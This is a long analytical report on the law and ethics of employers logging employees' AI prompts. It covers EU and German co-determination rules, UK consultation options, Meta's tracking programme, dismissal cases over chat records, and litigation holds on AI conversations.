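Under draft guidance from the European Commission, a law firm's system that scores associates on billing hours and how quickly they answer emails, then assigns work accordingly, is high-risk. A courier company's system that detects a parcel on the wrong route and alerts only the employee in charge is not, because it helps people do their work and monitors them only incidentally. By analogy, software that warns an employee about a client's tax number in a prompt is probably not high-risk, but software that turned those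 warnings into a "risk score" for each employee probably would be. The draft does not discuss DLP tools, so both conclusions are inferences.

Under the delay, a high-risk system already on the EU market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the new duties only if someone substantially modifies it after that date, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore use such a system to score its staff and avoid the Act's high-risk duties indefinitely, as long as nobody substantially modified it. The employer would still have to obey the GDPR, including the duty to tell employees what data it collects and why.

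### Two ways to monitor prompts

Suppose the imaginary insurer has 20,000 employees who send 200,000 prompts a day to its licensed assistant. It wants to stop clients' data from reaching the wrong place. One proposal is to store every prompt and reply and let each manager read their team's conversations. Another is to scan prompts for client identifiers, warn the employee, and store only the user, the time and the type of data found. A security team of six would see these records and could open a conversation only after confirming a specific reason with the privacy officer.

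| Factor | Full logs that managers read | Flagged events that a security team sees |
|---|---|---|
| Prior notice | Possible, if the notice plainly states that managers can read everything | Possible, if the notice lists what the scanner looks for and who sees the result |
| Extent of intrusion | All 200,000 prompts a day, plus replies, open to every manager | Software scans all prompts, but people see about 2,200 short records a day |
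| Legitimate reasons | Protecting client data is a good reason to check for leaks, but a poor one for reading harmless conversations | The record relates directly to a possible leak |
| Less intrusive means | The other proposal is one | Blocking uploads might be one, if staff can still do their work |
| Consequences | A manager may use a private remark or clumsy question in an appraisal | Usually a warning, with discipline only after a proper inquiry |
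| Safeguards | Few, since managers choose what to open | Small team, recorded access, and a second person's approval |

The 2,200 figure comes from the earlier scanner example, in which about nine in ten alerts were false. If the insurer stored the text of flagged prompts, the security team could read about 2,000 harmless ones a day, so it matters that the record contains only the type of data.

The first proposal would probably fail. Notice is the only factor it can fully satisfy, and in most American states that would be nearly enough. In Europe, the insurer would still have to explain why protecting a client's tax number requires a sales manager to read an employee's question about resigning.

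The insurer's best reply is that scanners miss things, such as Ms Wu's summary of audit problems, and that an employee may rely on a wrong AI answer. Both points weaken the claim that scanning achieves everything full access would. But managers can check letters and reports to customers without reading the prompts behind them. For sensitive documents without a recognisable pattern, the insurer could label files by data class and stop staff from uploading the restricted ones.

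The second proposal would probably pass, though a careless version could fail. If the scanner looked for medical terms, it would flag employees asking about their own health and raise the special category problem again. Scanning for client and policy numbers instead would avoid most of that. The insurer would also have to avoid giving managers a monthly count of each person's flags. Managers could use the count to judge performance, a purpose the insurer never declared, and with so many false alerts it would be weak evidence of who was careless.

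Suppose the security team then receives an alert that one prompt contained 400 client numbers, and the employee cannot explain it. The team now has a concrete reason to open that conversation, as the Dutch employer did when its employee threatened a leak. It has no reason to read the rest of the employee's history unless it finds one in that conversation.

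## Worker consultation and the legitimacy of prompt logging

The imaginary insurer's plan to record only flagged events would probably be lawful in Europe, but its employees might still resent it. Staff can also willingly agree to monitoring that data protection law forbids. Courts and regulators decide whether a prompt log is lawful, but whether staff see it as legitimate depends on whether they think the employer has a good reason for it and decided on it fairly. This matters to employers because staff who distrust the log can use a chatbot on their own phones, where the company records nothing.

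### What makes monitoring seem fair

In psychology, procedural justice means how fair people find an organisation's way of making decisions, whether or not they like the result. Alge (2001), in *Effects of Computer Surveillance on Perceptions of Privacy and Procedural Justice*, gave temporary workers computer tasks under different levels of surveillance. The workers found the surveillance fairer and less invasive when it covered activity relevant to the job and when they had some input into the process. Relevance improved the fairness ratings only by making the monitoring feel less invasive, while input also improved them directly. This suggests that consultation has some value even if the employer records just as much. However, temporary workers in an experiment have less at stake than employees worried about their next appraisal.

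Advance notice also helps. *Watching the Detectives* (Hovorka-Mead, Ross and colleagues, 2002) found that seasonal student employees who were warned about monitoring judged it fairer than those who were not. Constant reminders may have a different effect. In an office simulation by Stanton and Barnes-Farrell (1996), people who knew exactly when they were being monitored felt less in control than people who did not. Those who could delay or prevent the monitoring felt more in control and did better at the task.

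Employees' control over their data also matters after it is collected. In *Information Privacy in Organizations* (2006), Alge and colleagues surveyed 310 employees of one organisation and 303 from several others. Employees who felt they had control over how their employer gathered and handled their information felt more empowered at work, and those who felt more empowered did more creative work. This is relevant to prompt logging because people use prompts to try out ideas. But the surveys can't show whether feeling in control or feeling empowered came first, and a good manager might produce both.

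The average effects of monitoring are small. A meta-analysis of 70 samples by Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) found that monitoring was correlated with slightly lower job satisfaction (−0.10) and slightly higher stress (0.11). Each correlation accounts for about 1% of the differences between people. The correlation with performance was close to zero (−0.01). A larger meta-analysis by Ravid, White and colleagues (2023), covering 94 samples and 23,461 people, also found no evidence that monitoring improved performance. Workers had better attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive, but monitoring raised stress whatever form it took.

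An employer that consults its staff can therefore reasonably hope to reduce resentment, but should not expect to eliminate it. Much of this research concerns the monitoring of routine work, such as typing or telephone calls. Staff may react more strongly to having their prompts stored, because a question about resigning reveals much more about a person than a count of completed forms.

### What German works councils can block

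Under section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of its works council, which represents staff, to introduce or use technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest employment court, has long read "designed to" as "suited to", so the requirement applies even if the employer does not intend to monitor anyone. In 2016 the court applied the rule to a blood donation service's Facebook page, which ran on Facebook's servers rather than the employer's, because visitors could post comments there about individual employees.

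If the works council refuses and cannot reach an agreement with the employer, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. Until then the employer may not go ahead, and the works council can ask a court to stop it. Since 2021 it has been easier for a works council to bring in an outside expert when it has to assess AI. A separate law covers staff councils in federal public bodies. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb* (Zöllner, 2024) reports that this law has no such provisions on AI and that some observers want lawmakers to add them.

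### The Hamburg ChatGPT decision

The first German decision on co-determination and ChatGPT came from the Hamburg Labour Court on 16 January 2024. A global medical technology manufacturer had told staff they could use ChatGPT and similar tools at work. They had to use private accounts and pay any costs themselves, according to Fingerle and Schubert (2024). The company published guidelines and a manual on its intranet. Its works council sought a temporary injunction to ban the tools and make the company remove the guidance.

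The court refused, finding no right of co-determination under any of the three section 87 headings the works council relied on, which cover staff conduct, monitoring devices, and health and safety, as Employment Law Worldview explains. It treated the guidelines as instructions on how to do the work, which an employer may give alone. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, the court saw no monitoring risk because staff used the tool voluntarily, through a browser and on their own accounts. OpenAI might record what they typed, but the employer could not see it. The browser could reveal visits to ChatGPT, but the company already had an agreement with its employee representatives about browsers.

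The works council lost because the employer could not see the accounts, but an employer usually can see company accounts. A report of each user's message count, for example, is suited to monitoring performance even if no manager opens it, so a works council would almost certainly have a say. The same is true of DLP software that records an employee's name with each alert. The works council's right covers the use of a device as well as its introduction, so an employer that switched from storing flagged events to storing full prompts would probably need the council's agreement again.

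This gives employers an awkward incentive to leave work in private accounts. The Hamburg employer avoided negotiation by using private accounts it did not control, while an employer that buys company accounts to protect its clients has to negotiate. A scanner that warns employees on their own screens and reports nothing to anyone else might avoid the duty, since the employer would learn nothing about them, but that is an inference from the court's reasoning.

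The decision is also weak authority, because a court of first instance made it on an urgent application and other courts need not follow it. Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* noted in September 2024 that there was still little case law on employees' use of AI. In July 2024, however, the Federal Labour Court held that headsets which let managers listen to shop staff talking to each other counted as monitoring devices, although nobody recorded the conversations. By that reasoning, a dashboard that showed managers live AI use would need the works council's agreement even if it stored nothing.

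Negotiation gives employees more protection than a notice because an employer can rewrite its own policy but is bound by a works agreement, and the works council can go to court if managers ignore the terms. An agreement on prompt logs could list who may open a conversation and for what reasons, set a deletion date, and ban the use of message counts in appraisals.

### Britain's three options

British employers must carry out an impact assessment before high-risk monitoring, but no general law makes them negotiate over it. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised to make proposals for surveillance technology "subject to consultation and negotiation" with unions or elected staff representatives (quoted in Cantwell-Corn and Rhodes, 2026, for the Trades Union Congress, Britain's federation of unions). The government's consultation, which ran from 8 July to 30 September 2026, included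 that promise as one of three options, and the government said it might also do nothing.

The UK government set out eight principles that would apply to any monitoring tool:

1. Be clear about the purpose.
2. Explain the monitoring in terms that workers can understand.
3. Involve workers or their representatives.
4. Check for unfair or discriminatory results.
5. Prefer less intrusive methods and prevent "scope-creep".
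6. Keep people responsible for decisions, and let workers challenge them.
7. Consider dignity and wellbeing.
8. Review whether the system is accurate and still necessary.

Some of the government's examples apply directly to AI tools. An employer that wants to understand overall productivity can use aggregated data instead of data on individuals. An insurer that wants to know whether its AI licences are worth the money could count prompts by department without ranking its staff. The government also suggested piloting a system with a group of workers and adjusting its thresholds in response. That would suit a prompt scanner, since workers who receive false warnings are the first to notice them.

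| Option | What employers would have to do | If they did not |
|---|---|---|
| A: statutory code | Follow a code based on the principles, which would create no new legal duties | A tribunal could raise compensation by up to 25%, but only for a worker who won another claim, such as unfair dismissal |
| B: duty to consult and negotiate | Talk to unions or elected representatives before introducing monitoring or changing it significantly, with a view to agreement | Workers' representatives could go to a tribunal, which might make protective awards, payments to employees whom the employer failed to consult |
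| C: guidance | Nothing new | Nothing |

Under option A, a dismissed employee who won £20,000 could receive up to £25,000 if the employer had unreasonably ignored the code. An employee who merely stopped asking the company's chatbot about sensitive subjects would have no claim to which the code could apply. Only option B would guarantee that staff were consulted before logging began. It is still much weaker than the German rule, because the employer could go ahead without their agreement, though the government asked whether to require agreement for some high-risk systems.

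The government's main doubt about option B was practical. Employers often introduce monitoring through pilots and updates, so it may be unclear when a duty to consult begins. Prompt logging raises this problem because an employer may be able to turn on full capture by changing one setting. Lawmakers could address it by requiring consultation whenever an employer begins storing the content of messages or prompts. That rule would be easy to apply and would not cover every software update.

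Unions want option B. CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026) reports that the Communication Workers Union (CWU) wants employers to consult before they buy a system and to share their impact assessments. The TUC cites a 2020 survey of 7,500 members of the union Prospect, more than 70% of whom had "no confidence" in how their employers involved them in decisions on technology. In a 2022 poll reported by Computer Weekly, 82% of workers supported a legal duty to consult before monitoring, up from 75% in 2020. Union members are not typical of all workers, and it is easy to tell a pollster that you would like more consultation, but the support is broad.

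The government had first planned to present option A as its lead proposal, according to the British Retail Consortium's *Workplace Monitoring Technologies Consultation*, but it published all three options without stating a preference. The CWU noted on 30 October that the government still hadn't indicated one. On 3 December, *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (Hodge, 2026) described the matter as still under consideration.

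### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In the United States, notifying employees is often enough to make monitoring lawful, so they usually have to apply pressure after it has started. In April 2026 Meta told its American staff that it would record how they used their work computers. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) describes how the programme, the Model Capability Initiative, captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. Meta wanted the data to train AI agents in ordinary computer tasks, such as choosing from a dropdown menu. Recording keystrokes also captures any prompt an employee types, including words they delete before sending, even though the programme was not a prompt log.

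Meta said the data it collected by tracking employees was "not used for any other purpose", according to a company statement quoted in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). But staff could not check this, and at first they could not refuse to be tracked. Andrew Bosworth, the head of technology, told them, "There is no option to opt out," according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*.

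Employees began the *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, objecting that Meta had announced the programme to a limited audience and that nobody gave them a completed privacy review when they asked about one. Staff worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that they were training their replacements.

By early June the petition had more than 1,500 signatures. Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time, or ask for an exemption. The pause gave people some control, but they had to remember to use it before opening a bank statement or an email from a doctor. Petitioners said the pause did not go far enough and demanded that Meta scrap the programme.

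On 22 June Meta suspended the programme for a different reason. Staff across the company could access data it had collected, reportedly including private conversations, performance data and transcriptions. A Meta engineer discovered the problem, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that the company had designed the programme carefully, with privacy safeguards, and had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

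By mid-September more than 1,800 employees had signed. The programme was suspended but not cancelled, and Meta had indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme returned. Meta had not explained how it used the data or whether it had trained any models on it.

The petition won the pauses and exemptions, but the programme stopped because the collected data was exposed to colleagues. The signatories were a small share of Meta's workforce, and the company might well have carried on despite their objections. The exposure is the more useful warning for employers who log prompts. Meta may have kept its promise about purpose, since leaving data open to colleagues is not the same as using it for something else. But the promise did not limit who could read the data or keep private conversations out of a collection meant to teach software about menus.

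### The case for logging prompts

The best argument for logging is that an employer owes duties to people other than its staff. Suppose a client asks an insurer whether employees ever entered the client's medical claims into an AI tool. A log lets the insurer find the prompt, tell the client exactly what it contained, and ask the provider to delete it. Otherwise, the insurer can only ask its employees, who may have forgotten or may be afraid to say.

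The law also requires some firms to keep records. American brokerages must store their business communications, and a regulator investigating bad investment advice may want to know what the adviser asked the AI tool and what it answered. A cautious firm would keep a prompt even if it may be unclear whether it legally counts as a business communication.

Logs also help explain accidents. If a report to a customer contains an invented figure, a log can show whether the figure came from the AI tool or the employee's own notes. If an AI agent deletes a folder, the log can show whether anyone asked it to. Logs can sometimes protect employees. Someone wrongly suspected of uploading a customer list could point to the log. Without a log, it might be their word against a manager's.

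### The case against logging prompts

Critics' best reply is that many prompts are a form of thinking aloud, like notes to oneself. Employers never had a record of such thinking before, and they still managed to investigate leaks and satisfy regulators. A manager who reads such a prompt may mistake a passing thought for a settled opinion, or a sensible question for incompetence.

Employees who expect someone to read their prompts may also stop asking some questions. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism fell immediately after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Reading about terrorism when a security agency may be watching is quite different from asking a company chatbot about a spreadsheet, so the study doesn't show how much prompt logging would deter employees. Logging seems most likely to deter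 questions that could embarrass or endanger the person asking, such as whether a sales practice is legal, and those are often the questions an employer should most want staff to ask.

The last objection is that employers find new uses for logs. An employer that collects prompts to trace leaks may notice that the same records show who uses the tool least, or who seems unhappy. The Dutch company that dismissed a manager over his login times used records for a purpose its homeworking policy never mentioned. An employer with a prompt log would be tempted to reuse it in far more ways.

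Much of the disagreement over prompt logging disappears when employers vary it by type of prompt instead of keeping one full log for everyone. The arguments for logging are strongest for client files, regulated advice and actions taken by AI agents, while the arguments against it are strongest for everyday questions.

### Which designs answer which objection

| Concern | Design that answers it | What remains unsolved |
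|---|---|---|
| Clients need to know whether their data went into the tool | Record the names of attached files and any client numbers found, without the rest of the prompt | A summary that names no client goes unnoticed |
| Regulators require records | Store full content only for regulated roles, in a separate workspace | Staff in those roles have no private place to ask |
| Agents cause damage | Record each action and approval | The reason for an action may be in the prompt |
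| Prompts resemble thinking aloud | Keep everyday conversations briefly, and let employees delete them | An investigator may arrive too late |
| People stop asking | Open conversations only for listed reasons, tell the employee afterwards, and publish how often it happens | Staff have to believe the figures |
| Scope grows | Make a binding agreement with staff representatives that bans other uses | Most American employers have no union to agree with |

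The usual compromise is strict access rules, under which the company stores everything but lets almost nobody read it. These rules ease the fear that managers will browse conversations, and an employer can strengthen them by requiring both a staff representative and the privacy officer to approve each request. They protect less against leaks, as Meta's experience suggests, because a mistake in the settings can expose everything stored. Only deleting a private prompt, or never storing it, removes that risk. For most staff, storing prompts briefly is therefore a better default than keeping a permanent log behind strict rules, even though some investigations will fail for lack of evidence.

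Consultation can't settle all of these choices, but it can show an employer which objections its staff hold. The insurer could also test the claim that people stop asking questions when their prompts are logged. Its 20,000 employees each send about ten prompts a day. With the agreement of staff representatives, it could start full logging in some randomly chosen teams a month before the others and compare only the total number of prompts in each group. If the logged teams fell to eight prompts a day per person while the rest stayed at ten, the insurer would have lost a fifth of the use it was paying for in those teams, and employees would probably be sending some of the missing prompts from their phones.

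## From a logged event to discipline

A prompt log that an employer keeps to trace leaks can also become evidence against the employee who typed the prompts. Employers have mostly handled such evidence in the form of email, web and chat records. A disciplinary case usually starts with a software alert or a complaint. The employer then searches its records, interviews the employee and decides on a penalty, which the employee may challenge through an internal appeal and then in court. Employers that lose in court have often found a real message or upload but handled it badly.

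### What employers dismissed people for

In the 2007 survey by the American Management Association and the ePolicy Institute, 28% of the 304 companies had dismissed someone for misusing email, and 30% for misusing the internet. The table shows the reasons these companies gave.

| Reason | Dismissals over email | Dismissals over internet use |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive or inappropriate language or content | 62% | 84% |
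| Breaking any company policy | 64% | 48% |
| Excessive personal use | 26% | 34% |
| Breach of confidentiality rules | 22% | not listed |
| Other | 12% | 9% |

Companies could give several reasons, and "any company policy" overlaps with all the others, so that row adds little information. Confidentiality, a central worry about AI tools today, was the least common specific reason for email dismissals, cited by 19 companies, or about 6% of all those surveyed. Employers therefore had much more practice punishing offensive messages than leaks when AI tools arrived.

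Of the 43% of companies that monitored email, 73% used software and 40% assigned a person to read messages. Only about 17% of all the companies therefore had someone reading email, but 28% had dismissed somebody over email. Many of those dismissals probably began with a software alert or a complaint from a colleague.

Few of the American dismissals would have faced a legal test of fairness, because most private-sector employees in the United States work "at will", meaning that an employer may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. A poor investigation matters there mainly when the employee makes a different claim, such as discrimination. Courts in Britain and the Netherlands examine whether the dismissal itself was fair.

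### How one report led to twelve dismissals at BT

A British employee can claim unfair dismissal at an employment tribunal, a specialist court for workplace disputes. In a misconduct case, the tribunal asks whether the employer genuinely believed the employee was guilty, had reasonable grounds for that belief, and had investigated as far as was reasonable. It then asks whether dismissal was within the range of responses a reasonable employer could have chosen. Judges may not substitute their own view, so an employer can win even if the judge would have been more lenient.

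The telecoms company BT still lost its case after dismissing Kasam Khokhar and Lynsey Miller for gross misconduct, meaning conduct serious enough to justify dismissal without notice. It had reviewed three months of messages on Microsoft Teams, the workplace chat system, after one report of misuse at its Dundee call centre. PJH Law's *In Khokhar & Miller v British Telecommunications Plc* explains that a colleague had written angrily about another colleague, in words that implied violence if taken literally, and Khokhar and Miller had replied in support. HR Grapevine's *BT duo accused of 'inciting violence' against colleague in Teams chat* (2026) reports that BT alleged their messages could amount to inciting violence and, in one case, hate.

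Illingworth (2026), in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, reports that the judge found the managers "had approached matters with a completely closed mind" and awarded the two dismissed employees £26,396 and £31,553. The tribunal thought BT should have investigated more widely and considered a lighter penalty. BT had also not trained its staff to use the platform properly, according to Vioque (2026) in *BT To Pay £58K To Staff Members Fired Over Chat Remarks*.

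The fullest account of BT's method comes from the claim of another Dundee employee, Jack Caird, whom BT dismissed after what was evidently the same search. According to the Employment Tribunal's *Mr J Caird v British Telecommunications Plc*, BT's investigators looked through messages from 1 October 2024 to 9 January 2025 for any language that seemed concerning, and interviewed nobody. BT eventually dismissed 12 people at the centre.

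On 14 January Caird's line manager showed him three chats in a 15-minute online meeting, asked him no questions and suspended him. Two days later the manager recommended treating the case as gross misconduct. BT's procedure required an interview before that decision, so that a manager could deal with less serious matters without a formal hearing.

Caird first got to explain himself at the disciplinary hearing on 31 January. One charge was that he had called a colleague an "Arab bastard". He explained that supporters of Dundee United, the rivals of the football club he followed, are known as "the Arabs", and that the colleague was one of them. The manager hearing the case already knew the nickname and dropped the charge, which could have been settled two weeks earlier by asking him about it.

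The other charge concerned Islamophobia Awareness Month. Caird had shared a screenshot of an email about it and commented that it was "a full month", then added, "cos thats what this nation needs right now". He said he was objecting to the length of the campaign. The manager rejected this explanation but never mentioned the "full month" comment, which supported it.

The manager also held it against Caird that he had not reported his colleagues' much worse replies. BT had not charged him with this, and its policies did not state that failing to report a colleague could itself be misconduct. Caird probably lost his job because of this uncharged point, since the manager later told the tribunal that without it the outcome might have been different, and that he would probably have called Caird's comment misconduct rather than gross misconduct.

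The manager who heard the appeal had not checked what the charges were. He revived the charge his colleague had dropped, relied on the same uncharged matters and upheld the dismissal. Caird won his claim in November 2025, and BT had to pay him £10,926.46. Most of the award was increased by 10% because BT had not given him written notice of everything it was accusing him of, which the official British code on disciplinary procedure requires.

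### Why dismissals fail

BT went through three months of chats without asking the people who wrote them what they meant. The tribunal in Caird's case did not object to the length of the search, but a wide search makes mistakes more likely because it turns up material unrelated to the complaint. One of the three chats began with Caird's plans to visit Auschwitz, and a colleague replied with a tasteless joke. The tribunal found nothing improper in what Caird wrote, but both managers counted the exchange against him.

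An employer that searches private messages also risks a claim of constructive dismissal, in which the law treats a resignation as a dismissal because of the employer's conduct. Excello Law's *When is an employer justified in dismissing an employee* reports that in *Coleman v Thermoelectric Conversion Systems*, the employer's investigation of private WhatsApp messages went beyond reasonable limits, and the employee was entitled to resign and bring such a claim. The Conversation's *Your WhatsApp messages could get you sacked* describes research on more than 2,000 British cases since 2019 that involved WhatsApp, and explains that tribunals treat the messages like any other document. They will presumably treat AI prompts the same way.

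Prejudging a case is especially dangerous when the evidence is a prompt. An employee who asks a chatbot to "write a threatening email to a colleague" may be preparing a training course on harassment. The explanation may be three messages earlier, or it may not be in the conversation at all because the employee saw no need to mention the course. Investigators who decide from the flagged sentence alone will miss it either way.

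Uneven treatment can also make a dismissal unfair. British statute requires tribunals to judge fairness "in accordance with equity", which courts have read as including a duty to treat similar cases alike. But few cases are identical. *Tribunal rules on asylum seeker escorts' WhatsApp texts* (McCulloch, 2024) reports that Mitie, a contractor for Britain's interior ministry, dismissed two men who escorted asylum seekers over derogatory and racist messages in a workplace WhatsApp group. The Employment Tribunal rejected John Lehan's unfair dismissal claim but upheld David Maynard's in *Lehan and Maynard v Mitie Care and Custody Limited* (2024). An employer therefore has to weigh what each person did, even when the messages come from the same chat.

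AI logs make fair comparison harder because they mostly cover people who use the approved tool. The imaginary insurer might discipline an employee for pasting a client's file into its licensed assistant and never learn that a colleague had put the same file into a personal account on a phone. It also cannot investigate 2,000 alerts a day with equal care. If managers pursue the alerts about staff they already find difficult, those staff will be disciplined more often than colleagues who did the same thing.

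The fourth common weakness is that the employer had tolerated the practice. BT had encouraged staff to communicate through Teams since the pandemic and had never told them not to use it for informal chat. In the Beijing case, managers had recommended the AI tool. act legal's *Forwarding work emails to a private account* describes a similar failure, in which an employer that suspected a leak instantly dismissed someone for forwarding work emails to a private address. No explicit rule forbade this, and nothing showed that company secrets had reached anybody else. The judge remarked that the employee could just as easily have printed the emails and taken them home. That argument would be weaker for a chatbot, because a prompt goes to an outside company.

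Employers do win when the rule is clear and the conduct plainly broke it. DutchNews (2017) reported on a shop assistant whose employer dismissed her on the spot for using the internet instead of helping customers and watching for shoplifters. She knew about the shop's ban and had received several warnings, and the court rejected her claims, including one for severance pay. The content of messages can also justify dismissal. Irwin Mitchell's *Employee with ADHD dismissed for sending offensive messages* describes an employee named Duncan, whose employer found that his online chats contained deliberate and repeated abuse of colleagues. A British tribunal rejected his unfair dismissal claim but upheld three claims that the employer had failed to adjust for a disability, one of them because it insisted that he report sickness by telephone.

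### Discipline over AI use

At the end of September 2026, Illingworth wrote that no employer had been shown to have disciplined someone for what they typed into the employer's own AI tool. A Dutch case came close two months later, although the employer found the conversations by checking a laptop. IBTimes UK's *Boss Checks Sick Worker's Laptop, Finds $55,000 ChatGPT Severance Chats* (2026) describes a consultant on sick leave who had discussed with ChatGPT how to negotiate a severance package, and whose employer dismissed him immediately. The court found that using the work laptop while sick was blameworthy but not serious enough for instant dismissal, and awarded him £6,517.42.

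The reported reasoning concerns how serious the consultant's conduct was, so it is a poor guide to whether an employer may read such conversations. Under European law, that would depend on things like prior notice and a concrete reason to look. The ruling seems right about the seriousness of the conduct. People often ask lawyers and spouses how to negotiate a good exit, and asking takes nothing from the employer. The consultant might have been in more trouble if the conversations had shown that he was inventing his illness.

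Another Dutch employer instantly dismissed an employee who had made and distributed pornographic deepfakes, realistic fake images, of people who included female colleagues. Rotterdam.nieuws.nl's *Werknemer verliest baan na pornografische deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Limburg court found the instant dismissal unjustified because there was not enough proof that he had made such images again after an earlier offence. The court still found that the contract had rightly ended. The case concerned what he had done to other people, which an employer can forbid without an AI policy.

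Other sanctions have been based on the quality of the work. Monterie's *Advocate berispt na juridisch geknoei met ai* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Dutch disciplinary council reprimanded a lawyer for botched legal work caused by careless use of AI. In August 2026, Mr. Online's *AI-hallucinatie komt advocaat duur te staan* covered an Amsterdam case in which a lawyer's court papers quoted a nonexistent passage from case law. The lawyer could not explain at the hearing how it got there, and the judge ordered the lawyer's side to pay €2,300 in extra costs.

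Neither sanction depended on a prompt log, since anyone can look up a quotation and find it missing. A log might have shown whether the lawyer had asked the tool for real cases or had ignored a warning that it might invent them. These details matter more for the penalty than for guilt, because a lawyer must check a quotation wherever it came from.

So far, employers have struggled when they treated a prompt or an upload as the offence, while sanctions for bad work have held. But there are only a handful of cases, and the comparison makes discipline for bad work look easier to defend than it is. Those sanctions were a reprimand and a bill for costs, which are much lighter than losing a job, and they were imposed by a professional body and a court, not an employer. An employer that dismissed someone over a fabricated citation would still have to show that the employee knew about the duty to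 check and that a warning would not have been enough.

Undisclosed AI use would be harder to prove than either. A log can show that an employee asked for a draft, but not how much of it ended up in the report they handed in. The employer would also need a disclosure rule that clearly covered that kind of report.

### What a defensible procedure needs

Suppose the insurer's alert about 400 client numbers concerned a prompt to an outside chatbot. The steps below follow mainly from the British and Dutch rulings. American employers rarely have to take all of them, but doing so would help them if the employee later alleged discrimination.

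1. **Check the alert.** Confirm that the numbers really belong to clients, and establish which tool received them, from which account and when. An account name does not prove who typed the prompt. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *J Alom v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), an employee denied having sent the anonymous email that his employer had attributed to him. With AI tools, an agent may also have sent the data without the employee noticing.

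2. **Find the rule.** Write down the clause that applied on that day, and check whether the employee had received it and whether a manager had recommended the tool. If no rule covered the upload, the insurer should limit the damage, write the rule and train its staff. It would probably lose a dismissal case.

3. **Limit the search.** Start with the flagged conversation. Somebody outside the employee's line of management should approve any extension, and record the reason for it. The search should leave out conversations with or about lawyers, and any in which the employee is preparing a defence. People do use chatbots for this. Illingworth describes a woman without a lawyer who used ChatGPT to write her witness statement for a sexual harassment claim, and whose opponents then used this as an argument against her.

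4. **Ask before classifying.** Interview the employee before anyone calls the matter gross misconduct. Show them the whole conversation and ask what they were trying to do, why they chose that tool, and whether colleagues do the same. Suspension is hard to justify if cutting off access to the tool would remove the risk.

5. **Test the answers.** If the employee says that a manager suggested the tool, ask the manager. Find out whether the provider kept the data and can delete it, since this affects how much harm the upload could do. Evidence that helps the employee belongs in the file too.

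6. **Write precise charges.** "Misuse of systems" is too vague to answer. "On 4 March you pasted 400 client numbers into a chatbot that the company had not approved" can be admitted, denied or explained. If the investigation turns up something else, the insurer must add it to the charges in writing and give the employee time to respond, or leave it out of the decision.

7. **Let someone else decide.** The person who decides should not have run the investigation, and should read the original conversation instead of a summary. They should consider intent, harm, earlier warnings and what happened to others who did the same. For a first careless upload that the provider has deleted, training or a warning will usually be enough. Selling the client list would justify dismissal.

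8. **Hear the appeal afresh.** The appeal manager needs the charges, the full evidence and the reasons for the decision, and should not revive a charge that a colleague has dropped. The insurer should also keep the recording or full transcript of each hearing. In Caird's case, BT gave the tribunal summary notes of the appeal hearing that Microsoft Copilot had generated, but not the transcript from which Copilot had made them.

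## What happens to logs after they are stored

A company that stores messages to keep its systems running or to check on staff may later have to hand them to an opponent in a lawsuit. Out-Law News reported that courts had ordered 9.4% of the 435 employers in the 2001 survey to produce employee email, but that only 35.4% had a policy on which documents to keep and when to delete them. The others presumably kept or lost old messages largely by accident.

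### Email as evidence

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. A company must keep relevant email once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Shira Scheindlin, a federal judge in New York, worked out what this requires in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a series of rulings in 2003 and 2004. Laura Zubulake, an equities saleswoman at the Swiss bank UBS, had sued it for sex discrimination. UBS produced about 100 pages of email, but Zubulake had kept about 450 pages herself. Some of the missing messages survived only on backup tapes, and staff had deleted others after lawyers told them not to.

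Scheindlin held that when a company reasonably expects to be sued, it must suspend its routine deletion of relevant material, a step known as a litigation hold, and its lawyers must check that staff comply. UBS's duty began about four months before Zubulake filed a formal complaint, because the people around her already thought she might sue. Scheindlin told the jurors they could infer that the deleted messages would have hurt UBS. They awarded Zubulake $29.3 million in 2005.

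The case also gave companies a reason to delete email regularly. Companies are rarely penalized for deleting messages on a routine schedule before anyone expects a dispute, and they don't have to pay to search messages they no longer have. The US Supreme Court acknowledged another motive in 2005, when it overturned the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's conviction over shredded Enron papers and noted that companies commonly adopt such schedules partly to keep information from others, including the government. Since 2015, federal rules have reserved the harshest penalties for losing electronic evidence for parties that meant to deprive their opponent of it, so careless deletion is now less risky than it was for UBS.

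The same duties cover AI tools. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) advises lawyers to mention chat histories in litigation hold letters and to ask clients which AI tools their staff use, including note-takers that run in the background. Companies may not know the answer. *Ephemerality and Managing Records in the Age of AI* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) reports that much of what these tools create is designed to disappear or ends up somewhere the organisation did not expect.

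### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats that consumers had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for using their articles to train its models, and they wanted to search users' chats for copies of those articles.

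The order covered free and paid personal accounts and the smaller Team plan, but not ChatGPT Enterprise. If an employee pasted a client's file into a personal account and then deleted the chat, OpenAI still had to keep the file's contents. The duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI kept those it had already set aside for the case.

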